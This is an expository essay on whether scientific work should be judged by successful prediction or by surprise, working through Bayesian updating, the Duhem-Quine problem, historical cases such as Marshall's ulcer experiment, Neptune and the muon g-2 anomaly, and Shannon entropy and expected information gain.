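# Prediction or surprise: how scientific theories, results and experiments should be judged

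## What would it mean to judge science by prediction or by surprise?

Scientists, philosophers of science and funding agencies disagree about how to judge scientific work. One old view is that good science makes predictions that come true. A researcher works out from a general idea what an observation should show, then makes the observation and finds that it matches. A rival view is that a result everyone expected teaches very little, and that the experiments worth running are those whose outcome nobody can predict.

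The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens made an early case for prediction in *Treatise on Light*, whose preface is dated January 1690. He wrote that geometers prove their propositions from fixed principles, whereas a student of light has to check his principles by the conclusions that follow from them. He thought this method could not give the certainty of geometry but could give a probability "scarcely less than complete proof", above all when someone predicts a new phenomenon and then finds it. In 1847 the English philosopher William Whewell made prediction a requirement, writing that hypotheses "ought to foretell phenomena which have not yet been observed" (quoted in Today in Science History). The later stock example of a successful prediction is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which implied that starlight passing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, a tiny angle. In 1919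 Arthur Eddington and other astronomers photographed stars around an eclipsed Sun and found a bending that supported the theory.

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, made the opposite case in an August 2010 interview with the journalist Kathryn Schulz for *The Wrong Stuff*, Slate's series about error. He said that a politician loses by admitting a mistake, but engineers "want to be wrong half the time", because someone whose experiments always confirm what he thought is not getting enough information from them. "You want your experiment to be like the flip of a coin", he told her. He was describing work on Google's search engine, where his colleagues tested each of their many ideas against the existing version on sample searches and found that perhaps half of them helped. He did not extend the advice to all engineering. He had come from NASA, where nobody wants a shuttle to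 blow up, and he pointed out that a bank cannot accept losing one transaction in a million.

Sixteen years later, the social scientists Evans, Petroff and King (2026) made a broader claim in *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, a short essay in *Science*. They took from information theory the principle that "only surprises carry new information". Readers learn little, for example, from a study showing that people in a conservative American town tend to vote Republican. The essay opens with two graduate students who have the same data and the same sound findings. One writes for the subfield whose intuitions shaped the study, and the other for readers who expected something else. Evans and colleagues judge the second dissertation more valuable because it changes more people's minds. But they require more evidence for a claim the further it lies from the prevailing view, and they call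 a surprising finding that rests on a single weak study "hype".

Many people value both prediction and surprise. A writer in The Conversation, for example, says that the discovery of the Higgs boson and the detection of gravitational waves added weight to the theories from which physicists had predicted them decades earlier, but also describes failed predictions as the most exciting part of science.

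### Degrees of belief

A result is expected or surprising according to how probable someone thought it was. Probability here means degree of belief, or credence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that something is the case has a credence of 0.8 in it. A person's credences in a full set of competing possibilities must be non-negative and add up to 1. When evidence arrives, the person should drop the possibilities it rules out and scale up the rest in proportion. The credence before the evidence is called the prior, and the credence afterwards is called the posterior.

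Bayes's theorem relates the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true to the probability of the hypothesis given that observation. A case from medicine shows how it works. In the early 1980s most specialists blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, working in Perth, Australia, suspected a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. After months of failing to infect pigs with it, Marshall grew some bacteria from a patient and swallowed them. His hypothesis was the general claim that the bacterium causes disease in the stomach. His prediction concerned one observation, that a healthy man who swallowed it would develop gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining.

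Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptical colleague thinks the hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true. Suppose also that a volunteer would have a 90% chance of developing gastritis if the hypothesis were true, and a 10% chance, from some other cause, if it were false. Imagine 100 cases that look just like this one to the colleague.

- In 20 of them the hypothesis is true, and the volunteer falls ill in 18.
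- In the other 80 it is false, and the volunteer falls ill in 8.

So the volunteer falls ill in 26 cases out of 100, and the hypothesis is true in 18 of those 26. A colleague who learns that Marshall fell ill should raise the probability of the hypothesis from 20% to about 69% (18/26). Had Marshall stayed well, the colleague should have lowered it to just under 3%, because the hypothesis is true in only 2 of the other 74 cases.

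The theorem does the same sum in symbols. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, and disconfirms the hypothesis when it lowers that probability. Confirmation in this sense comes in degrees and falls well short of proof, so the colleague at 69% still has good reason to ask for another experiment.

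### Whose surprise?

Marshall's prior was higher than 20%. He told Slate that he and Warren were fairly sure within two years of starting. Nine of the first eleven patients he treated with antibiotics had seemed to recover, and he would have expected only one to recover on any other treatment. If his prior was 80% and everything else stays the same, he expects the hypothesis to be true in 80 cases out of 100, with illness in 72, and false in 20, with illness in 2. The volunteer falls ill in 74 cases, so illness raises Marshall's confidence to 72/74, or about 97%.

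The colleague gave the event in Marshall's stomach a 26% chance of happening and shifted by 49 percentage points when it did, while Marshall gave it a 74% chance and shifted by 17. It was still a real test for Marshall, who said that if nothing had happened, it would have been "a spanner in the works for the whole theory" and he might have gone off to another career. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Their work was a prediction that came true for them and a shock to much of their profession, so whether it was a success of prediction or of surprise depends on whose expectations are meant.

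The word "surprise" introduces a second ambiguity. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026), a paper on the interpretation of statistical tests, distinguishes two technical uses. In one, an outcome is surprising if it has a low probability under a model that the analyst provisionally treats as true. In the other, from the Bayesian tradition, surprise is how much the outcome changes someone's beliefs. An outcome is often surprising in both senses, as it was for the sceptical colleague, but not always. Any particular sequence of heads and tails in twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, yet most such sequences change nobody's mind about the coin.

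Researchers can exploit the looseness, as Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, described in *The “scientific surprise” two-step* (2014). He had been criticising psychology papers that drew dramatic conclusions from small, noisy samples, where the researchers could have analysed the data in many ways and settled on one that gave a striking pattern. Researchers who face this criticism reply that their theory predicted the result all along, yet they call the same result surprising when they publicise it. Both claims can be true, as they were for Marshall. But a prediction that outsiders find incredible needs better evidence than a small, noisy sample, and calling the result expected doesn't provide that evidence.

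### Theories, results, proposals and researchers

Huygens, Evans and colleagues, and Norvig were also judging different kinds of things. Huygens wanted to know whether to believe a theory of light. Evans and colleagues judge papers, which report finished results. Norvig was talking about experiments that nobody has run yet. People who hire or fund scientists often want to judge the scientists themselves. A standard that works for one of these four may be useless for another.

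Surprise matters even when we are deciding how far to believe a theory, where prediction looks like the natural standard. The colleague's jump to 69% depended on how rarely a volunteer would fall ill if the hypothesis were false. If the chance of illness had been nine in ten in that case too, 72 of the 80 false cases would have produced an ill volunteer, and the colleague would have ended at 18/90, the 20% he started with.

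The Nobel Prizes suggest that scientists value both expected and unexpected results. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) sorted 33 prize-winning discoveries into two groups, using a distinction drawn by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In 19, scientists first found that something was there and only later worked out what it was. In the other 14, they already had a description of the thing and then established that it existed. The Nobel Prize website describes all 19 discoveries in the first group as surprising and 13 of the 14 in the second as expected. It describes 14 of the first group and 7 of the second as revolutionary. These descriptions were written after the fact, and the sample leaves out surprising and expected results that came to nothing. The counts are still evidence against the idea that a result has to be unexpected to matter.

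A proposed experiment has no result yet, so the person deciding whether to run it can weigh only the possible outcomes. Norvig's coin flip applies most directly here. If the outcome is already close to certain, running the experiment won't change anyone's beliefs much. When Gelman quoted Norvig's remark in his blog post *If you do experiments and you're always right*, a reader who worked in biomedicine added that the ethical case for experimenting on patients also becomes less clear as doctors become surer which treatment will do better.

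But a list of possible outcomes can include only those its author thinks of. *Scientific Promise* (2026), a philosophical study of how to assess research before it is done, gives the discovery of the cosmic background radiation as an example. Radio astronomers found an unexplained noise in their horn-shaped antenna and thought the pigeons living in it might be the cause. The noise turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe, which no assessment of the antenna's prospects had included. An experiment can also turn out exactly as expected but gain value later because its field has changed how it judges results. Reviewers of the original proposal could hardly have applied those later standards.

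Some funders lean towards stated predictions. Physics Today's *pretending to hypothesize* reports that one British scientist did hypothesis-driven work because a national research council favoured it. The reasoning was "No hypothesis, no money". The same article notes that many physics laureates had no carefully formulated hypothesis and were looking into something that might be interesting.

Judging a researcher means interpreting a track record, which is easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. Someone writes down the results of 100 coin tosses in advance, and the first 99 come out as written. The probability of doing that by luck is about one in 630 billion billion billion. The successes are therefore evidence about the person as well as the coin. Most people would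 conclude that the predictor has some reliable method, however unlikely that seemed at the start, and would bet on the hundredth prediction being right.

By Norvig's rule, though, someone who is right 99 times out of 99 is choosing experiments badly. The two verdicts are compatible because they depend on different people's expectations. The record impresses the onlookers because they gave each toss even odds, while the predictor was almost certain of each result. A scientist could also get 99 out of 99 by testing only what everybody already knew, so the count alone can't distinguish the two cases.

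The European Research Council, which pays for basic research across the European Union, reported in 2018 that most of the work it funded was high-risk and that 79% of the projects had produced a breakthrough or a major advance. *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today*, a list of ideas for reforming research funding, treats this combination as close to absurd. It suggests independent audits to catch programmes whose grants fail too seldom, with 50% as a possible threshold. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't separate the risk of a proposal from the value of the finished result. A team's prediction can fail and the project can still produce a major advance, so whether 79% is suspicious depends on what the auditors would count as a failure.

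How much should a successful prediction count in favour of a theory, and how much should a failed one count against it? Does the same answer apply to a paper, a proposal or a career, and does it matter who expected the result? A funder with a fixed budget cannot leave these questions open for long, because it has to choose, before either has a result, between an experiment that will probably come out as predicted and one that could go either way.

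## How does a prediction differ from the hypothesis behind it?

Before Barry Marshall swallowed his bacteria, he spent months trying and failing to infect pigs with them. Someone could have counted that against his hypothesis, since a germ that causes disease in one mammal's stomach might be expected to do the same in another's. Marshall kept the hypothesis and tested it on himself instead. This was reasonable, because the claim that the bacterium causes disease in people implies nothing about pigs. To predict anything about pigs, he also had to assume that the bacterium can live in a pig's stomach as it does in a human one.

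A hypothesis is a general claim about how some part of the world works, and scientists can usually test it in many ways. A prediction states what one particular observation will show. Hendry (2023), in *Prediction in ecology and evolution*, also allows predictions about the present and the past, provided that the person making them does not yet know the answer. The claims that connect a hypothesis to a prediction are called auxiliary assumptions, and they are often so ordinary that nobody writes them down.

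### From hypothesis to prediction

*When are hypotheses useful in ecology and evolution?* (Betts, Hadley and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with trees that grow slowly high on a mountain. One hypothesis is that they lack nutrients there. The prediction is that, if this is true, fertilising the trees should make them grow faster.

1. The hypothesis is that a shortage of nutrients slows the growth of trees at high elevation.
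2. The auxiliary assumptions are that the fertiliser contains the missing nutrient, that the roots can take it up, that the dose does not harm the trees, and that the instrument for measuring trunks can detect a few years' extra growth.
3. The conditions are the details of this experiment: these plots, at this height, with fertiliser every spring for three years.
4. The prediction is that trunks in the fertilised plots will thicken faster than trunks in the plots next to them.

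The derivation of a prediction has the form "if H and A and C, then O", where H is the hypothesis, A is all the auxiliary assumptions together, C is the conditions and O is the predicted observation. Short definitions tend to leave out A. Hendry, for example, defines a hypothesis as something that generates a prediction which must be true if the hypothesis is correct, but this holds only when the assumptions are correct as well. Even if a shortage of nutrients is limiting the growth of some trees, they will not respond to phosphate if the nutrient they lack is nitrogen.

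### Where the two come apart

One hypothesis can yield many predictions. *Writing the Basic Science Hypothesis* (2019), a guide for medical writers, gives the example of a hypothesis that a certain gene in a bacterium makes a toxin that sickens mice. A researcher could predict that mice will stay healthy if the gene is switched off in the bacteria that infect them, that the purified toxin alone will sicken mice, or that a harmless bacterium will become dangerous if given the gene. In practice, researchers test few of the predictions they could. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* (Betini, Avgar and Fryxell, 2017) sampled 100 papers from five leading journals. Studies that tested a single hypothesis averaged 2.5 predictions when they started from a theory and 2.1 when they started from an observed pattern.

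Rival hypotheses can also share a prediction. Switching off the gene might weaken the bacterium so much that it could not infect anything. The mice would then stay healthy even if the gene had nothing to do with a toxin. An older example concerns the shape of the Earth. At noon on the longest day of the year, the Sun stood overhead at Syene in southern Egypt but about 7 degrees from overhead at Alexandria, about 800 kilometres north. The Greek scholar Eratosthenes explained the difference by a round Earth and a Sun so far away that its rays arrive parallel. A flat Earth with a small Sun about 6,300 kilometres up would give the same angle at Alexandria. A measurement at a third place can distinguish the two hypotheses. At a place 4,000 kilometres north of Syene, the Sun would stand about 36 degrees from overhead under the round-Earth hypothesis and about 32 degrees under the flat-Earth one.

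A false hypothesis can predict correctly for a long time. Snowshoe hares are white in winter and brown in summer. Betts and colleagues imagine a researcher who studies them only in winter and finds that whiter hares survive better. The hypothesis that whiteness protects hares would pass every test until the snow melted. White hares would then start to die in greater numbers, because their protection came from matching their background.

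People also make predictions without a hypothesis. Someone who says the salt is in the next supermarket aisle is making a prediction, and so is a conservation planner who uses a statistical model to say where a rare bird lives without any idea why it lives there. Such predictions can be very useful, but it is hard to know where they will stop working. Betts and colleagues report that one of their own models fitted the region where they built it but failed completely in another region 250 kilometres away.

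*Predictions are overrated* (2020), a physics blog post, explains how a swindler can produce correct predictions too. He writes to thousands of people about a share price, telling half that it will rise and the other half that it will fall. The next week he does the same with only those who received the right guess. If he starts with 8,000 people, after three weeks 1,000 of them have seen him be right three times in a row. He has no theory of the stock market, and his next prediction will be no more reliable than a coin toss.

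### How often do scientists mix them up?

McPherson (2001), in *Teaching & Learning the Scientific Method*, recalled that when he began asking doctoral students in oral examinations what a hypothesis is, more than ten years earlier, nearly all of them confused it with a prediction. He had made the same mistake himself. *Hypothesis and predictions*, a blog post by an ecologist, quotes his account of a manuscript in which he and a co-author wrote "hypothesis" seven times where they meant "prediction". Three reviewers, an associate editor and the editor-in-chief of a major international journal read it without objecting. These are one teacher's recollections, but Strode (2015), in *Hypothesis Generation in Biology*, also reports much confusion among students and their teachers.

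Betts and colleagues drew 268 articles at random from 22 journals that publish ecology and evolution, and gave a reader up to ten minutes with each article's abstract and introduction. They found a hypothesis about a cause in 26% of the articles and several competing hypotheses in 6.7%. In another 8.5%, the researchers had stated only a prediction of which way the result would go. The readers may have missed some hypotheses, since they had little time and a paper can rest on a hypothesis without stating it. They also accepted phrases such as "we expected", so not all of the 8.5% had misused the word "hypothesis". The count is better evidence that ecologists often leave their hypotheses unstated than that they call their predictions hypotheses.

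Correcting the label isn't always enough. *Hypothesis and predictions* objects to a paper whose authors "hypothesize" that warming and extra carbon dioxide will increase forest growth in their simulated landscape. It suggests that the real hypothesis is that warming and carbon dioxide affect forest growth, but this is just a vaguer version of the same prediction. A better hypothesis would give a reason for the increase, for instance that cold springs keep the growing season short. That reason would imply further predictions about when in the year the extra growth should appear.

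### Which premise is false?

The distinction matters most when a prediction fails. If H, A and C together imply O, and O does not happen, it follows only that at least one of H, A and C is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics in 1906. The American philosopher W. V. Quine widened it in 1951, arguing that a person can keep believing any statement by changing enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this difficulty the Duhem-Quine problem.

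As logic, Quine's point is hard to fault. But some changes of belief are much more reasonable than others, and probability can show which. Suppose a researcher gives a hypothesis a prior of 0.9 and an auxiliary assumption, say that a new instrument works, a prior of 0.6. Suppose that the two are independent, so that learning about one alone would tell her nothing about the other. The predicted outcome is certain if both are true and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise. In 100 such cases:

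| | Cases | Cases in which the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 54 | 0 |
| Hypothesis true, auxiliary false | 36 | 18 |
| Hypothesis false, auxiliary true | 6 | 3 |
| Both false | 4 | 2 |

The prediction fails in 23 cases, and the hypothesis is true in 18 of them, so the hypothesis's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.78 (18/23). The auxiliary assumption about the instrument is true in only 3 of the 23, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.13. A scientist can therefore put most of the blame on the instrument without being stubborn. If the priors were swapped, the same failure would lower the hypothesis's probability to 0.13 and the assumption's only to 0.78.

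Replacing the figure of 0.5 with 0.1 or 0.8 would change how often the prediction fails, but not the proportions of the three kinds of failure. Those proportions do change if some faults are more likely than others to make the prediction fail. Suppose a bad instrument would hide the predicted outcome only one time in ten, whereas a false hypothesis with a good instrument would always make the prediction fail. Out of 100 cases, there would then be 3.6 failures with a true hypothesis and a bad instrument, 6 with a false hypothesis and a good instrument, and 0.4 with both at fault. The probability that the hypothesis is true drops to 36%. So a scientist who wants to blame the equipment has to show that faulty equipment would have produced this result, and not merely that equipment is sometimes faulty.

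### Uranus and Mercury

Astronomers faced the problem twice in the nineteenth century with the same hypothesis, Newton's law of gravitation. By the 1840s Uranus, then the outermost known planet, was clearly not where their calculations put it. The calculations relied on Newton's law and on the assumption that astronomers knew of every body that pulled noticeably on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each kept the law, gave up the assumption and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune within about one degree of where Le Verrier had told him to look.

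Karl Popper, the philosopher who put refutation at the centre of scientific method, held that the orbit of Uranus had at first sight refuted Newton's law. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, disagrees. He argues that the failed prediction would have counted against the law, even provisionally, only if astronomers had had good reason to think that no planet lay beyond Uranus. They knew very little about that region and were unlikely to have found a planet there by chance, so they had assumed there was none only for convenience. Some philosophers have praised Le Verrier and Adams for a useful dogmatism, but Bamford does not think it dogmatic to doubt the claim with the least support. The arithmetic above supports him, because when a prediction fails, most of the blame falls on a weakly supported assumption rather than a well-supported law, even before anyone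 has found a planet.

Mercury also strayed from its calculated path. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun was moving forward slightly faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. After an amateur astronomer reported a dark spot crossing the Sun's face, the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Observers looked for it for decades, including during eclipses. Several reported sightings, but nobody could confirm one.

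Le Verrier had reasoned the same way both times, with better grounds the second time because the method had already worked once, but this time the search found no planet. Take the 23 failures in the table and let the auxiliary assumption be that there is no unseen planet. Suppose that a search would find such a planet four times out of five if it existed. One empty search cuts the 18 cases in which the law is true and the planet real to 3.6, and the 2 cases in which the law is false and the planet real to 0.4. The 3 cases with a false law and no planet all remain. The probability that the law is true is now 51%, and a second empty search lowers it to 19%.

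These numbers are invented, and astronomers were far more than 90% confident in Newton's law. They also had possible explanations other than a single planet, such as a ring of small bodies or a slight bulge in the Sun. Still, in 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that the law might need a tiny adjustment. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity replaced the law and accounted for the whole excess without any unseen matter, so the hypothesis that had led astronomers to Neptune was, strictly speaking, false.

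### The muon

In a more recent case, physicists kept both the hypothesis and the measurement. The muon is a short-lived particle, like an electron but heavier, that behaves as a tiny magnet. Physicists describe the magnet's strength with a number, g. In the simplest theory, g is exactly 2, but particles that briefly appear and disappear around the muon raise it by about one part in a thousand. Every kind of particle contributes to this increase, including any that physicists have not discovered, so measuring it precisely tests the hypothesis that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, is complete.

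An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which published its final results in the 2000s, found a larger excess than theorists had calculated. As the calculations improved, the gap grew to about 3.5 standard deviations. The gap was one reason physicists built a more precise experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago. In 2020 an international group of theorists, the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, published a reference prediction that lay about four standard deviations below the measured value, as *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) recounts. If the prediction and the stated uncertainties were right, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 16,000 tries. Many physicists hoped that an unknown particle was causing it.

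But the prediction had a weak premise. Part of the excess comes from particles made of quarks, and because the equations for those are very hard to solve, the theorists had inferred this part from other laboratories' measurements of collisions between electrons and positrons. Meanwhile a collaboration known as BMW, after Budapest, Marseille and Wuppertal, computed it directly on supercomputers by dividing space and time into a grid, or lattice. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) write in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* that this calculation removed the disagreement completely. The Theory Initiative adopted lattice results in 2025, which changed the contribution from 6931 ± 40 to 7132 ± 61, in units of one hundred-billionth (*Precision Muon Physics*, 2026).

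That shift of 201 units is about fourteen times the uncertainty of the measurement. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) puts the world average at 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 in the same units and describes results that have stayed stable over decades. A prediction that moves towards an already known measurement deserves some suspicion, but the lattice calculation starts from the theory of the strong force and does not use the muon's magnetism as an input, so nobody could simply adjust it to fit.

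By the end of 2026 the disagreement with the Standard Model has gone. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) describes what remains as "nothing missing". The agreement is less exact than the measurement would allow, because the uncertainty in the quark part alone is four times the experimental one, and a small effect of unknown particles could still lie within it. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) explains that the older method still looks sound, which makes its different answer a new puzzle. The electron-positron experiments disagree among themselves, and *Lepton Magnetic Moments* proposes that correcting the data for the mixing of two particles would remove most of the difference. Physicists are now looking for the false premise in the experiments behind the earlier prediction rather than in the Standard Model.

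### Surprise at which level?

A failed prediction does not necessarily refute the hypothesis behind it, and a result can be surprising as an observation without greatly changing confidence in the hypothesis. In the worked example, the prediction had a 23% chance of failing, so the failure was fairly surprising. It lowered the researcher's confidence in the instrument by 47 percentage points and her confidence in the hypothesis by only 12.

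The gap between the levels can be much wider. Suppose the researcher thinks the instrument has only a 10% chance of working and everything else stays as before. The prediction now has about a 55% chance of succeeding, which is close to the coin flip that Peter Norvig recommended. But the probability of the hypothesis only moves from 90% to 91% if the prediction succeeds, or to 89% if it fails. Someone who says an experiment could go either way may mean only that nobody can guess what the instrument will show. A funder also needs to ask whether the result could change the probability of the hypothesis much.

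## How much is learned when a prediction comes true, and when it fails?

An experiment's result can be impossible to predict and yet barely change the probability of the hypothesis. Anyone comparing experiments therefore needs to measure learning about the hypothesis separately from surprise at the result. The tools for doing this come from telephone engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, worked out how much capacity a telegraph or telephone line needs to carry messages. He deliberately ignored what the messages meant. He argued that it matters to an engineer only that each message comes from a set of possible messages, because the system must be able to carry any of them.

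### How surprising is an outcome?

If someone gave an outcome the probability p before it happened, its surprisal is

surprisal = log₂(1/p)

Surprisal is measured in bits, a word that Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. An outcome that was certain to happen has a surprisal of zero, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. Heads on a fair coin therefore has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an outcome with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2.

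Surprise is measured by the logarithm of 1/p, rather than by 1/p itself, because the surprise of unrelated outcomes should add up, whereas their probabilities multiply. If two unrelated outcomes each have a probability of one in eight, the chance of both is one in 64. Using 1/p, each outcome scores 8 but the pair scores 64. With the logarithm, each scores 3 bits and the pair scores 6. Shannon felt that two punched cards ought to hold twice as much information as one. *A Quantitative Measure of Experimental Scientific Merit* (Knuteson, 2007), a proposal for comparing physics experiments, applies the same idea to discoveries, since stapling two papers together should not change their total merit. Apart from the choice of unit, the logarithm of 1/p is the only measure that both falls steadily as p rises and adds up in this way.

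Before anyone knows the outcome, the most one can work out is the average surprisal, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Shannon called this average the entropy:

entropy = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

The sign Σ means that the terms for all possible outcomes are added together. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A prediction with a 92% chance of success has an entropy of 0.92 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 3.64, or about 0.40 bits. This is lower than the coin's entropy because failure, though it would be very surprising, is unlikely.

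Shannon gave another argument for this formula. He wanted a measure of uncertainty that changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and stays the same when one choice is split into two stages. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One could toss a fair coin to settle whether the first outcome happens (1 bit) and then, half of the time, choose between the other two at odds of two to one (0.92 bits). The total is 1 + 0.92/2 = 1.46 bits, which is what the formula gives for all three outcomes at once. Shannon proved that no other formula meets his three requirements, apart from the choice of unit. But he gave the proof little weight, and wrote that the real justification lay in the definition's implications.

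Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all the outcomes are equally likely. Norvig's coin flip has the highest entropy of any experiment with two possible outcomes.

### What does the outcome teach about the hypothesis?

Scientists usually care about outcomes because of what they reveal about hypotheses, which surprisal does not measure. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, its landing point always has a high surprisal, as does a particular sequence of coin tosses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, point out that someone who already knows these odds learns nothing from where the dart lands.

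*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and separates those that measure the mismatch between prediction and observation from those that measure a change in belief.

Information gain measures the change in belief. Suppose a result x moves the probability of a hypothesis h from P(h) to P(h | x). The logarithm of the ratio between them shows how much evidence the result gives for h, and it is negative if the probability fell. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so the next step is to average over all of them, using the new probabilities as weights:

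information gain from x = Σ P(h | x) × log₂[P(h | x) / P(h)]

Information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. It is zero if the result changes no probabilities and positive if it changes any. If a result proves a hypothesis that had a prior probability of one in ten, the information gain is log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits, which is the surprisal of learning that the hypothesis is true.

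Someone can learn a lot from a result and still be less certain than before, so the uncertainty a result removes is a poor measure of how much they learned. Take the invented figures for Marshall's experiment on himself, in which a volunteer falls ill 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Someone who was 90% sure of the hypothesis and then saw the volunteer stay well should drop to 50%. The entropy of this person's beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, even though the information gain is 0.74 bits. Over all the possible results of an experiment, the average information gain equals the average fall in entropy. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that an observation never increases uncertainty on average.

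For an experiment that nobody has run yet, the relevant quantity is this average:

expected information gain = Σ P(x) × information gain from x

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived the measure from Shannon's work. He meant it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. The standard advice for designing an experiment is to maximise the expected usefulness of its results, but scientists seldom have a clear idea of how useful each result would be. Bernardo (1979) showed that maximising expected information is a special case of this advice, given a reasonable restriction on what counts as useful. The measure ignores the importance of the question, so a bit of information about a trivial question counts for as much as a bit about a cure.

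### A confident prediction

Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 0.9 and makes an outcome E certain. If the hypothesis is false, E still has a probability of 0.2. In 100 such cases:

- In 90 the hypothesis is true, and the prediction succeeds in all of them.
- In the other 10 it is false, and the prediction succeeds in 2 and fails in 8.

The prediction succeeds in 92 cases, and the hypothesis is true in 90 of those, so success raises its probability from 0.9 to 0.978. The information gain is

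0.978 × log₂(0.978/0.9) + 0.022 × log₂(0.022/0.1) ≈ 0.118 − 0.048 = 0.07 bits

If the prediction fails, the hypothesis must be false. That possibility had a prior of 0.1, so the information gain is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. Failure happens only 8% of the time, so the expected information gain is

0.92 × 0.07 + 0.08 × 3.32 ≈ 0.064 + 0.266 = 0.33 bits

About four fifths of this comes from the possibility of failure. The next table compares these figures with those for the same test of a hypothesis that starts at 0.5.

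| | Prior 0.9 | Prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the prediction succeeds | 92% | 60% |
| Probability of the hypothesis after success | 0.978 | 0.833 |
| Information gain from success | 0.07 bits | 0.35 bits |
| Information gain from failure | 3.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain | 0.33 bits | 0.61 bits |

We learn much more from one failure of a confident prediction than from one success, in this case nearly fifty times as much. But a funder has to choose a test without knowing its result, so the worth of the test is the average of what we would learn from both results, weighted by their probabilities. Ranking the two tests by their most informative result would pick the wrong one, because the failure that yields 3.32 bits is so unlikely that the test at even odds is expected to yield nearly twice as much.

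The principle that only surprises carry new information, which Evans and colleagues took from information theory, is therefore too strong. A result that was certain beforehand carries none, but a success that had a 92% chance carries a little. At a prior of 0.9, about a fifth of the expected gain in information comes from such successes. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) value experiments by how much they are expected to shift beliefs, and point out that beliefs also shift when confidence in a leading idea grows.

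Each further success provides less information than the last. If the first prediction succeeds and a scientist runs a second, independent test of the same kind, another success yields 0.015 bits. The expected gain from the second test is 0.11 bits, a third of the expected gain from the first.

People learn more from a prediction's failure than from its success only if they were confident it would succeed. Marshall's sceptical colleague thought there was only a 26% chance that Marshall would fall ill, so the colleague learned more about the hypothesis from the illness (about 0.8 bits) than continued good health would have provided (0.2 bits).

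*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) shows that the surprisal of an outcome equals the information gain plus the surprisal the outcome would still have, on average, if one knew which hypothesis was true. In the test at a prior of 0.9, failure has a surprisal of 3.64 bits. Information gain about the hypothesis accounts for 3.32 bits, and the other 0.32 remain because even a false hypothesis leads to failure only 80% of the time. In the dartboard example, none of the surprisal is information gain.

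### Can anyone expect to be persuaded?

A hypothesis that is true is either true in a case where E happens or true in a case where E does not happen. Its prior is therefore the sum of two probabilities:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

Each term on the right is the probability of an observation multiplied by the probability of the hypothesis given that observation:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

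The right-hand side is now the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of ending up with each. So the expected posterior equals the prior. Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, but the rule itself is older. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier versions by statisticians and philosophers, and quotes the mathematician Joseph Doob, who compared learning to a fair game against nature.

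In the worked example, the probabilities after success and after failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is, average to the starting probability: 0.92 × 0.978 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.9. Success raises the probability by 7.8 percentage points and failure lowers it by 90. Failure therefore moves the probability 11.5 times as far as success, and it is 11.5 times less likely. In any test with two outcomes, the less likely outcome moves the probability further, by the same factor by which it is less likely.

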